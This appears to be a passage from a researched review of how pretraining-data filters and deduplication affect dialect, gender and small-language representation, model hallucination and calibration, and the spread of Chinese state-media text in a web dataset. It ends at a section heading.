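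The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

Words for sexual orientations were more closely associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. The team read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

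Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page, using a program fitted to 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that the program labelled as African American English, 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes a racial slur that many people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it, and word matching doesn't account for the speaker.

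### How common is African American Language in training data?

The blocklist explains only part of why this dialect is rare in training data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect program as Dodge and colleagues to search 12 open datasets for African American Language, their name for the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The program flagged 0.11% of C4's pages without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, so most of the scarcity comes from the web crawl or from C4's other filters.

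| Dataset | Documents flagged as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share in RedPajama-v2 is 200 times the share in FineWeb-Edu, although the RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample and could be off by half. FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier seems to have cut the share to about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a special case because it is meant to hold only educational text, so they give 0.007%, for the first RedPajama dataset, as their lowest figure.

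All these shares are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts flagged in C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The program was least accurate when it gave the highest probabilities. The readers confirmed only 23% of the texts it scored above 0.9, compared with 45% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the texts they did not confirm were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. Comparing the datasets is still informative if the program makes similar errors in each, but nobody checked its errors outside C4. The same errors affect Dodge and colleagues' removal rates.

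Some of the text that does contain the dialect represents it badly. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 share runs of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, and the true figure is probably higher because no collection of lyrics is complete. Lyrics are a real use of the dialect, but they differ from the way people talk to a chatbot. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, and others were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell something.

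The readers also judged that 24.5% of the dialect texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures are weak evidence, because the readers agreed with each other no more often than chance on stereotypes and only slightly more often than chance on appropriateness. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 without the blocklist, which suggests that the list removed some demeaning text along with the harmless pages.

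The blocklist also changed the grammar of the remaining text. A missing form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most frequently detected feature before filtering but was much less common afterwards. Use of such features varies with region and class, so a filter may exclude some speakers of the dialect more than others.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, with half of the texts flagged as African American Language and half as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts flagged as African American Language. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in formal English.

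This test may exaggerate the filters' bias against the dialect. It used only texts with at least a 0.8 probability of being in the dialect, but the readers had confirmed less than a third of those in C4, so some filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms instead. The flagged texts were also shorter on average, and many filters penalize short pages.

Another test avoided the labelling problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations between speakers of the dialect than to keep tweets or lyrics. But the web has few such transcripts, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. The test had no matching transcripts in mainstream English, so it cannot show whether filters treat everyday speech in the two varieties equally.

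### Why do English pages fail an English test?

Language-identification software guesses a page's language from its words and letter sequences, and the developer sets how probable that guess must be for the page to be kept. C4 required a 99% probability of English, whereas *Olmo 3*, with different software, requires 65%.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose English fails such tests. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people or organizations describe themselves, and extracted from it each site's topic, location and, for individuals, occupation. They then ran ten filters, four for language and six for quality, on one other page from each site.

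One common language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Sometimes the software misclassified English that contained many names of products, people or places. Other removed pages did contain two languages, such as an English text followed by its Chinese translation. A filter that gives the whole page one label can discard good English because of the other language on the page.

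Subject matter explains some of the gap, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a group of manufacturers and equipment sellers, whose pages often score badly. But all four language filters scored Asian sites lowest even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and page length. They found no clear link between a country's scores and its economic output. Their figures probably understate the problem, because the study included only pages that had passed a loose English check.

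### What does resemblance to good sources leave out?

Quality classifiers exclude people less directly, by giving higher scores to pages that resemble the examples of good text they were trained on. GPT-3's filter was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random crawl pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. The newspapers belong to one genre, and their addresses can be matched with census data.

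For 968 of the schools, the team estimated how much each local factor changed the average score when the others stayed the same. Any one of these differences added about one percentage point:

- an urban share of the county's population 14 points higher
- a share of adults with a college degree 17 points higher
- homes worth twice as much
- four times as many students

The team estimates that, with these effects combined, a school in an entirely urban county would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county, if homes in the urban county cost four times as much and the share of adults with degrees is 40 percentage points higher. But all the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample excluded schools that had no website or used other publishing software.

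Topic affected the score more than location did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling the length raised it by nine. A short personal piece about a local restaurant would therefore score low even if the student wrote it well.

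The filter's scores had little to do with other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues compared 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference in scores, so a false story written in a professional style can pass the filter. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Scores were especially high for essays on whether advertisements exaggerate. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than ordinary fan fiction, and the filter can reject them.

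Lucy and colleagues found similar differences between occupations. In their simulations, when a GPT-3-style filter removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by self-described realtors. When it kept only the highest-scoring tenth, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations generally scored slightly higher. Unexpectedly, nearly all the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organizations' pages, even on the same subject.

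Simple rules also remove more pages on some subjects than on others. One widely used set, from DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 47% of the pages from women's fashion sites and 19% of those from law sites. Many of the low-scoring fashion pages were lists of products, whose content was probably mostly in the pictures. Removing these pages may do a text model very little harm, but removing an essay is more clearly a loss.

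FineWeb-Edu's classifier changes the mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu and found that education, history, culture and politics made up a larger share of the educational subset, while business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and property made up a smaller share. This shift suits an educational filter, but models trained on the subset get less text about everyday commerce and leisure.

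One remedy is to compare pages only with others on the same subject. *Olmo 3* discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within each topic, whereas DCLM applies one cutoff to all pages. Filtering by topic avoids ranking a page about food against a page about an election, but it still ranks that page against more formal writing about food, so it does less for dialects and personal styles.

### Do filters remove women more often than men?

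Filters for harmful text remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, while quality filters do the reverse. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English pages from Common Crawl. They identified about 128,000 mentions of people per sample and looked up those people's gender and origin in the database Wikidata. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

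| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia examples | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked examples | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. The relative gap is large, but these filters remove few mentions of anyone. Quality classifiers remove far more mentions and have the opposite effect. The classifier in the last row would raise women's share of mentions from 21% to 25%.

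Part of the gap in the harm filters comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad. The study counts the people mentioned on pages rather than those who wrote them, and only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry.

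A quality filter cannot replace a harm filter. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences, but over 90% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based one kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

Ordinary readers might keep most of what harm filters remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged. They also wanted to remove some that every filter passed, such as an advertisement for sexual webcam shows. But the researchers chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure may not apply to filtered text in general.

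Stranisci and colleagues also report that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's blocklist flagged 77% of those with transgender mentions and 49% of those with cisgender mentions. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% and 5.7% respectively. Because these percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how often filters remove transgender mentions overall.

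### What happens to small languages?

When a language has few web pages, pages mislabeled as that language can outnumber the real ones. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a small language, and the language identification software mislabels one in 10,000 of all other pages as that language. Even if the software finds every real page, ten of every eleven pages with that label are in some other language. The same error rate would hardly matter for English because so many pages really are in English.

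Checking the labels requires people who speak the languages. Dodge and colleagues describe a 2021 audit in which 51 volunteers, who together spoke 70 languages, examined five multilingual web datasets for mislabelled and low-quality text. FineWeb2 now covers more than 1,800 combinations of language and script, far more than a group of that size could check.

Machine translation is harder to catch, because a translated page is in the language on its label. Dodge and colleagues found a lot of it even in English text. Google's patent site, which translates foreign patents by machine, supplied more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, although some of those offices also accept English translations. One large translated site could make up a much bigger share of the text in a language with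 few original pages, though this is inferred from the size of such languages rather than measured.

Small languages also lack the good examples needed to train a quality classifier. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues therefore tried using examples from other languages in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). They trained a classifier only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to select French pages. A one-billion-parameter model trained on those pages scored slightly higher than one trained on pages selected by a French classifier.

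The method looks promising, but Turki and colleagues trained models only on French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, which all have plenty of web text. They also trained their classifier with text such as exam questions, encyclopedia entries and instructions as good examples and random web pages as bad ones, assuming that these pages are mostly boilerplate, informal prose or noise. In a language whose web pages are mainly informal, such a classifier could discard much of the ordinary writing that exists.

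### Does the missing text change the model?

Language models work less well for speakers of some dialects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports lower performance on non-standard varieties in translation, question answering and conversation. It attributes such gaps partly to data selection, but a gap in a finished model is not enough to tell whether filtering caused it. The dialect may have been rare in the crawl before filtering, or post-training may have favoured mainstream English.

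Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three versions of it without the pages that had high toxicity scores. The mildest filter kept 85% of the pages and the strictest kept 22%. The filtered models wrote less toxic text, but the team's methods for reducing toxicity also raised loss on held-out text, especially text about marginalized groups or in their dialects. Loss does not measure how much worse the model's answers would be for people who write in those dialects.

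*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports the same pattern for methods applied after pretraining. Further training on non-toxic text, or steering the output away from toxic words, raised loss more for African American English than for white-aligned English. The paper traces this to biased labels in the training data for toxicity classifiers. Pretraining filters often use similar classifiers, so they could do similar damage, but this experiment did not change the pretraining data.

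*FineVision* (2025), which presents a dataset for models that learn from images and text, cites a 2024 experiment that restricted web data to image-text pairs in English. The resulting model did better on Western-centred tests but worse on cultural understanding and for underrepresented socioeconomic groups, losses that the Western-centred tests alone would not have shown.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It describes a classifier that applies FineWeb-Edu's standard to over 100 languages. To train it, the researchers translated about five million pages into English and scored the translations with the original classifier. They then tested whether models trained on pages the new classifier selected knew less about particular regions and cultures.

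The models did not do worse overall. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 38.2% when trained on data selected by the adapted classifier and 38.0% when trained on data that had passed only heuristic filters. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, the model scored 61.6% with the adapted classifier's data and 61.4% with data selected by a classifier built from multilingual examples. It scored only 59.3% when the adapted classifier had learned only from English pages, so the translated pages may have helped.

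The averages hide differences between countries. On questions about Japan, the model with the adapted classifier scored 71.7% and the model with the multilingual classifier scored 79.3%. On questions about France, they scored 57.1% and 64.3%, but these percentages match eight and nine correct answers out of 14, so the gap could be a single question. The model with the adapted classifier scored higher on questions about China and Brazil.

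The researchers conclude that adapting a classifier to other languages does not by itself add a regional or cultural bias if the original classifier has none. Their CulturalBench test compared two quality classifiers, so it would not show a bias that both share. The large models had also trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers applied the new filters to the last 63 billion, less than 1% of the total. By then, a model could have learned about a region from pages that the filters would have removed.

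## How do duplicates and filters affect invented facts and calibration?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make up facts, such as a birthday or a court case, and state them as fluently as true ones. In theory, a model should invent more when a larger share of the facts in its training data appear only once, and deduplication can increase that share. In small experiments that support part of this theory, repeating some training examples made some models invent less but also made them less well calibrated. There is less evidence on quality filters, and it comes mainly from one study of small models.

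### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 50 of its answers and gets 40 of those right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 30 right, which is 60%. The gaps are ten points and zero, so the average gap is five points. This average is the expected calibration error.

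Accuracy is different from calibration. Compared with the model in the example, which got 70 answers right, a model that got only 40 right but was 40% confident in every answer would be less accurate but perfectly calibrated. A model that got 95 right with 70% confidence would be more accurate but worse calibrated.

The theory of invented facts uses a related definition of calibration for text that a model writes without being asked a question. It groups statements that the model produces with about the same probability. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group, taken together, appear as often in its output as in its training documents.

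A model can be calibrated in this sense and still produce many false statements. Suppose it gives each of 100 statements a probability of 0.1%, for a total of 10%. Only ten of them are true, and each of those makes up 1% of the statements in the documents, which also totals 10%. The model is then perfectly calibrated on this group, even though 90% of what it produces from the group is false.

### Why facts seen once matter

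Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the training data sets a minimum rate of invention for a calibrated model. Leaving out two small corrections, the bound is:

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration

The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by the number of statements in the training data. Miscalibration measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model's output is from calibrated output.

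Suppose the training documents contain 10,000 statements of fact, counting repeats, and 2,000 of them give facts that appear only once. Because that share is 20%, at least about 20% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements will be false. A miscalibration of 0.05 lowers this minimum to about 15%. The main correction to the bound accounts for chance in which facts the sample contains. For 95% confidence, this correction lowers the minimum by about five more percentage points with 10,000 statements, but by only 0.2 points with ten million.

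The proof has three main steps:

- The facts seen once indicate how many facts are missing. By a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, the share of facts seen once is roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. Here, about 20% of further statements would be facts that the training data lacks.
- A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about the same total probability, so about 20% of its output consists of statements that were not in its training data.
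- The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all of that 20% is false.

The last step holds only for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example. A model can learn the year only by reading it. But a model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly judge that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that pair.

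Kalai and Vempala describe an artificial program that memorizes its training facts and makes up others at random, at a carefully chosen rate. The program is well calibrated, and its share of false statements is close to the share of facts seen once in training, so no general lower bound on false statements by calibrated models could be much higher than that.

### How does deduplication change the count?

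Suppose that the other 8,000 statements in the example are 400 facts with 20 identical copies each. One might be the year a bridge opened, in a tourist board's paragraph that 19 other sites have copied. Deduplication leaves one copy of each paragraph, or 2,400 statements in total, so the share of statements whose fact appears only once rises from 20% to 100%. According to the bound, a model calibrated to the deduplicated text would invent nearly all the statements it generates, even though the text contains the same facts as before.

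This absurd result arises because the data violate the theorem's assumption, stated by Das and Srivastava (2026) in *Innovation*, that training data are independent draws from one source. Nineteen sites that copied the tourist board are not 19 independent draws. Their copies make the source look more thoroughly sampled than it is, so the 20% figure before deduplication is probably too low. The deduplicated text is not an independent sample either, because a program has removed the repeats.

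Deduplication should change real datasets less than it changes this example. In the theorem, differently worded statements of a fact count as repeats, but most deduplication compares wording. If 20 people each wrote about the bridge in their own words, the opening year would still appear 20 times after deduplication.

The bound also concerns the mix of everything a model generates unprompted. Removing copies makes obscure facts a larger part of the training text, so a calibrated model should write about obscure subjects more often and make more mistakes as a result. Its overall rate of invention could rise even if it were no less accurate about the bridge. As a separate effect, removing copies might also make it less accurate about the bridge, since models reproduce details better after training on more copies.

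Web text also breaks the theorem's assumptions that each document contains one statement and that every statement is true. The theorem treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, although some are much more plausible than others. The formula therefore cannot predict how often a model trained on a real crawl will invent facts. It does give researchers a reason to expect more invented facts when more facts are rare, and they can test this.

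### Repeating examples on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran such tests on very simple models and then on small language models. The journal PNAS published the study in February 2026.

The simple models learned film facts from IMDb. Each fact was a list of six items: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. The models generated each item based only on the one before it. Such a model easily invents facts because, for example, the year it generates depends on the genre but not on the film.

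To vary the share of facts seen once, the researchers made some facts much more common than others and then drew 10,000 statements independently at random, as the theorem requires. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. At the upper end, the theorem's minimum share of false statements would have been close to 100% with perfect calibration, but miscalibration also rose, which lowered the minimum.

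When Miao and Kearns counted 312 of 5,000 training examples (about 6%) twice, the rate of invented facts fell by half in some cases, but the model became less well calibrated. The effect was largest when many facts appeared only once. It disappeared when they counted every example twice, because doubling all the counts leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

In one experiment on language models, researchers generated 10,000 biographies of invented people. Each gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job title and employer, in one of several sentence patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned four existing models, which means they trained them further, on samples of these biographies. The share of biographies that a model saw only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across samples, while the total amount of training stayed the same. Models that saw fewer biographies only once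 learned faster, invented fewer facts and recalled details more accurately.

The main result comes from the smallest model, T5-Small. In the sample, 27.65% of the biographies appeared exactly once. Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times each. The share of false statements fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed higher. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repeats.

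Only 5% of the examples were repeated, but they made up about a third of the text in each pass, because repeating 500 of 10,000 examples ten times gives 5,000 copies.

The result also depended on the type of model and on when the repeats came:

| Models | Repeats at the end | Repeats at the start | Repeats at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Less invention | Little change | Little change |
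| GPT-2 Medium and Large | More invention | 8–10% less invention | Little change |

GPT-2 resembles today's assistants more closely than T5 does, because it predicts each token from the ones before it. T5 first processes the complete input with one part of the network, then generates output with another. The benefit was much smaller for GPT-2, and repeating examples late in its training did harm.

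Miao and Kearns think repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it produces them more often and produces fewer low-confidence statements. If so, a model could invent less just by generating more text about a few familiar people. That would do little for someone who asks about a person who appears only once in the training data. Accuracy on direct questions stayed flat, which fits this explanation. Miao and Kearns also warn that the repeated facts may appear too often in the model's open-ended text. They suggest repeating the facts that appear once instead of a random selection, but they did not test this.

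### Do the results carry over to pretraining?

Miao and Kearns's experiments suggest that repeating true statements can make a small model invent fewer facts when it learns a small set of structured facts. This is narrower than their claim that the findings challenge the assumption that deduplication is always beneficial. They chose the repeated examples at random from a set with no false statements, whereas the most copied web pages include a lot of spam and boilerplate. Heavy repetition of a small part of the data also makes pretraining less efficient, an effect that would not show up in a short fine-tuning run on biographies.

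Uzunoglu and colleagues tested larger models, again with fine-tuning. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples seen once from 0% to 100%. They tested gpt-oss-20b on materials from the same database that were held out of its training. As the share rose, the model proposed more correct and more incorrect formulas that were not in its training data.

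Facts seen once may therefore help a model as well as harm it. The original theorem leaves almost no room for true statements that the model has not read, because it treats all unseen statements as equally unlikely. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a group of plausible candidates. If a share γ of a model's guesses from this group is true, the ratio of discoveries to inventions is:

discoveries / inventions = γ / (1 − γ)

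When half of a model's guesses are true, it makes one correct guess for every invented fact, and when a fifth are true, the ratio is one to four. A developer who removed the rare examples would therefore get fewer correct guesses as well as fewer invented facts.

The same experiments support the idea that repetition harms calibration. After three or five training passes over the second set of examples, gpt-oss-20b's calibration error on the test materials rose with the share of examples seen once, whereas after one pass the error stayed nearly flat.

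Counting how often a fact appears is also harder than the theory suggests. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted chemical systems, meaning sets of elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide count as two occurrences of the same system. They counted a 200-letter DNA sequence as seen once if no other example overlapped with it on more than 150 letters. A web page may state dozens of facts, and the share of facts seen only once would depend on what counts as one fact.

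Neither team pretrained a model on the same web text with and without its duplicates. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave open whether the effects of seeing facts once in one training stage last, build up or disappear in later stages. Any claim that deduplicating a crawl makes a base model invent more facts is therefore an inference from theory and fine-tuning results.

### Does educational filtering change calibration?

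In the most direct experiment on filters, *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. The web text came from RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM and made up 25%, 45% or 65% of the mixture. RefinedWeb is filtered much less strictly for quality than the other two.

The team tested the models on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks in four categories. For each benchmark, they recorded the model's accuracy and its average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the answers it chose. They then calculated the correlation between accuracy and confidence across the benchmarks in each category, which they call alignment. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the model is more confident on the benchmarks where it does better.

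The table shows how the results before any fine-tuning changed when FineWeb-Edu replaced RefinedWeb. Language inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Category | Accuracy, 240 million (points) | Accuracy, one billion (points) | Alignment, 240 million | Alignment, one billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.1 | +2.5 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Common sense | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
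| Language inference | +5.0 | −4.4 | −0.80 | +0.16 |
| Meaning of words and sentences | +1.0 | −1.3 | +0.13 | −0.06 |

The gain in science was similar at both sizes, as expected from educational pages. In language inference, the smaller models' accuracy rose while their alignment fell from 0.68 to −0.12, but the larger models' accuracy fell while their alignment rose slightly, from −0.26 to −0.10. Fan and colleagues conclude that educational filtering can improve accuracy while damaging calibration, and that tests on small models can mislead developers about larger ones.

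The large alignment numbers support the conclusion about calibration less than they appear to, partly because alignment measures whether confidence and accuracy rise together across benchmarks, not whether they match. If a model's confidence on four benchmarks is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and its accuracy is 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1, yet the model is overconfident by 40 points on every benchmark. Averaging over a whole benchmark also hides whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

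The language inference category has only four benchmarks, so each correlation is based on very few points. One of the four has just 56 questions. The models also seem to have learned little about this task. Two benchmarks offer two answers and two offer three, so random guessing would average about 42%. Even after fine-tuning, the billion-parameter models averaged between 43.2% and 44.1%. When accuracy is this close to guessing, small differences between benchmarks can easily change the sign of the correlation.

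Alignment varied just as erratically with the amount of code. In the billion-parameter models, alignment on language inference was −0.32 with 25% code, −0.64 with 35% and +0.26 with 45%. Much of this variation may be noise, because a real effect of code would probably not make alignment fall and then rise so sharply.

The mixtures also differed in their code, which came from StarCoder in those with RefinedWeb and from The Stack v2 in those with FineWeb-Edu. DCLM makes a better comparison because its mixtures used the same code source as FineWeb-Edu's. In the smaller models, alignment on language inference was 0.54 with DCLM and −0.12 with FineWeb-Edu, so different code does not explain the whole drop. In the larger models, the gap was smaller, with 0.01 for DCLM and −0.10 for FineWeb-Edu. But DCLM is also heavily filtered, so this comparison is between two kinds of filter.

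All the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the experiment did not measure how often the models invent facts in free writing. A stronger test would keep the code fixed, repeat the training runs, and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on individual answers.

### What can finished assistants tell us?

Post-training can change a model's confidence and its willingness to guess. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a standard set of instructions and answers, then checked whether the data mixtures that produced the most confident base models still produced the most confident models afterwards. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the correlation between confidence before and after fine-tuning was 0.66 for the smaller models and 0.41 for the larger ones, so fine-tuning seemed to change the larger models' relative confidence more. Commercial developers usually add further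 stages, such as training on feedback, that this study did not include.

Current assistants differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and reports how often they give a wrong answer when they fail to give the right one:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines the other 20 has a guessing rate of 50%, because it answered half of the 40 questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for this test, put two of Google's models lowest among the leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5.5 in October, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers OpenAI's models in November.

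| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still guess more often. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the results page, at 68%. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That gives a guessing rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

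These rates do not measure calibration, because the test does not record how confident a model was in each answer. A rate of 4% also does not contradict the bound on invention, because the bound applies to a calibrated model that writes statements freely, and an assistant can decline to answer.

The rates are even weaker evidence about the effects of duplicates and filters in pretraining, because the models differ in size, training data and post-training, and a developer can train an assistant to say that it does not know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the questions, the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that drop came from post-training and how much from new pretraining data.

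Developers also have a reason to encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers reward models for attempting every question. Post-training a model to score well on such benchmarks could make it guess more, whatever its pretraining data contained.

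## Do models adopt claims that many sites repeat?

A language model can pick up claims that a government's media repeat across the web. The most detailed evidence comes from six linked studies that the journal *Nature* published together in May 2026. The one study that changed a model's training text found that news articles scripted by the Chinese state made the model's answers more favourable to China's government. The researchers did not vary the number of copies of each article, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from repetition and how much from the articles' content.

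### Truthfulness and honesty

A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if its statements match what it internally represents as true. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, but thousands of pages give the year as 1932. A model that has learned 1932 and gives that year is honest but not truthful. A model that has learned 1931 from an archive, but answers 1932 because most pages do, is neither honest nor truthful.

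Research on state media mostly measures which side an answer favours, rather than whether it is truthful or honest. A favourable answer may be true, false or a matter of judgement. Researchers need a reliable reference to check truthfulness, and to check honesty they also need evidence of what the model represents, for example from its internal activity.

### Chinese state media in a training dataset

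In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, for text from two collections of Chinese news they call "state-coordinated". One collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

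About 3.1 million of 189 million documents (1.64%) matched a state article. A document counted as a match if its similarity to the article, measured by shared five-word sequences, was at least 0.2. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this cutoff. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text was copied from the other or both came from a common source, and the other assistant judged that this was true of 95%. Most matching pages share only some sections with the state article, and many are jumbles of unrelated content.

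The rate was much higher among pages with keywords for Chinese leaders and institutions, where between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, compared with 8% of all Chinese pages. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. The team's list of official and news sites is probably incomplete, so the true share may be higher. Still, the researchers think crawlers collect most of this text from ordinary sites, after standard official language has spread across the Chinese web.

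Documents matching state text outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but the comparison is uneven because it counts state text wherever it appears and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for Wikipedia text the same way, 0.13% of the documents matched, which lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1.

### Why did deduplication leave this text in?

The 3.1 million matches remained after CulturaX had been deduplicated. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that cleaning rules cut the Chinese part from 444 million documents to 258 million. MinHash, using runs of five words and a similarity threshold of 0.8, then removed 14% of those. A search for pages with the same web address removed another 2%.

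An invented example shows how the text gets through. Suppose a state article contains 400 different five-word runs. Two websites reprint all of it, each on a page with 1,200 other runs of its own. The measure that Waight and colleagues used, cosine similarity, divides the number of shared runs by the square root of the product of the two totals. For the article and either page, this gives:

400 / √(400 × 1,600) = 0.5

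Both pages therefore count as matches. But deduplication compares the two web pages with each other, using the Jaccard similarity:

400 / (1,600 + 1,600 − 400) = 0.14

This is far below 0.8, so both pages stay, each with a complete copy of the article. A search for repeated passages would find these copies but miss official phrases that people work into their own sentences.

### Does scripted news change a model's answers?

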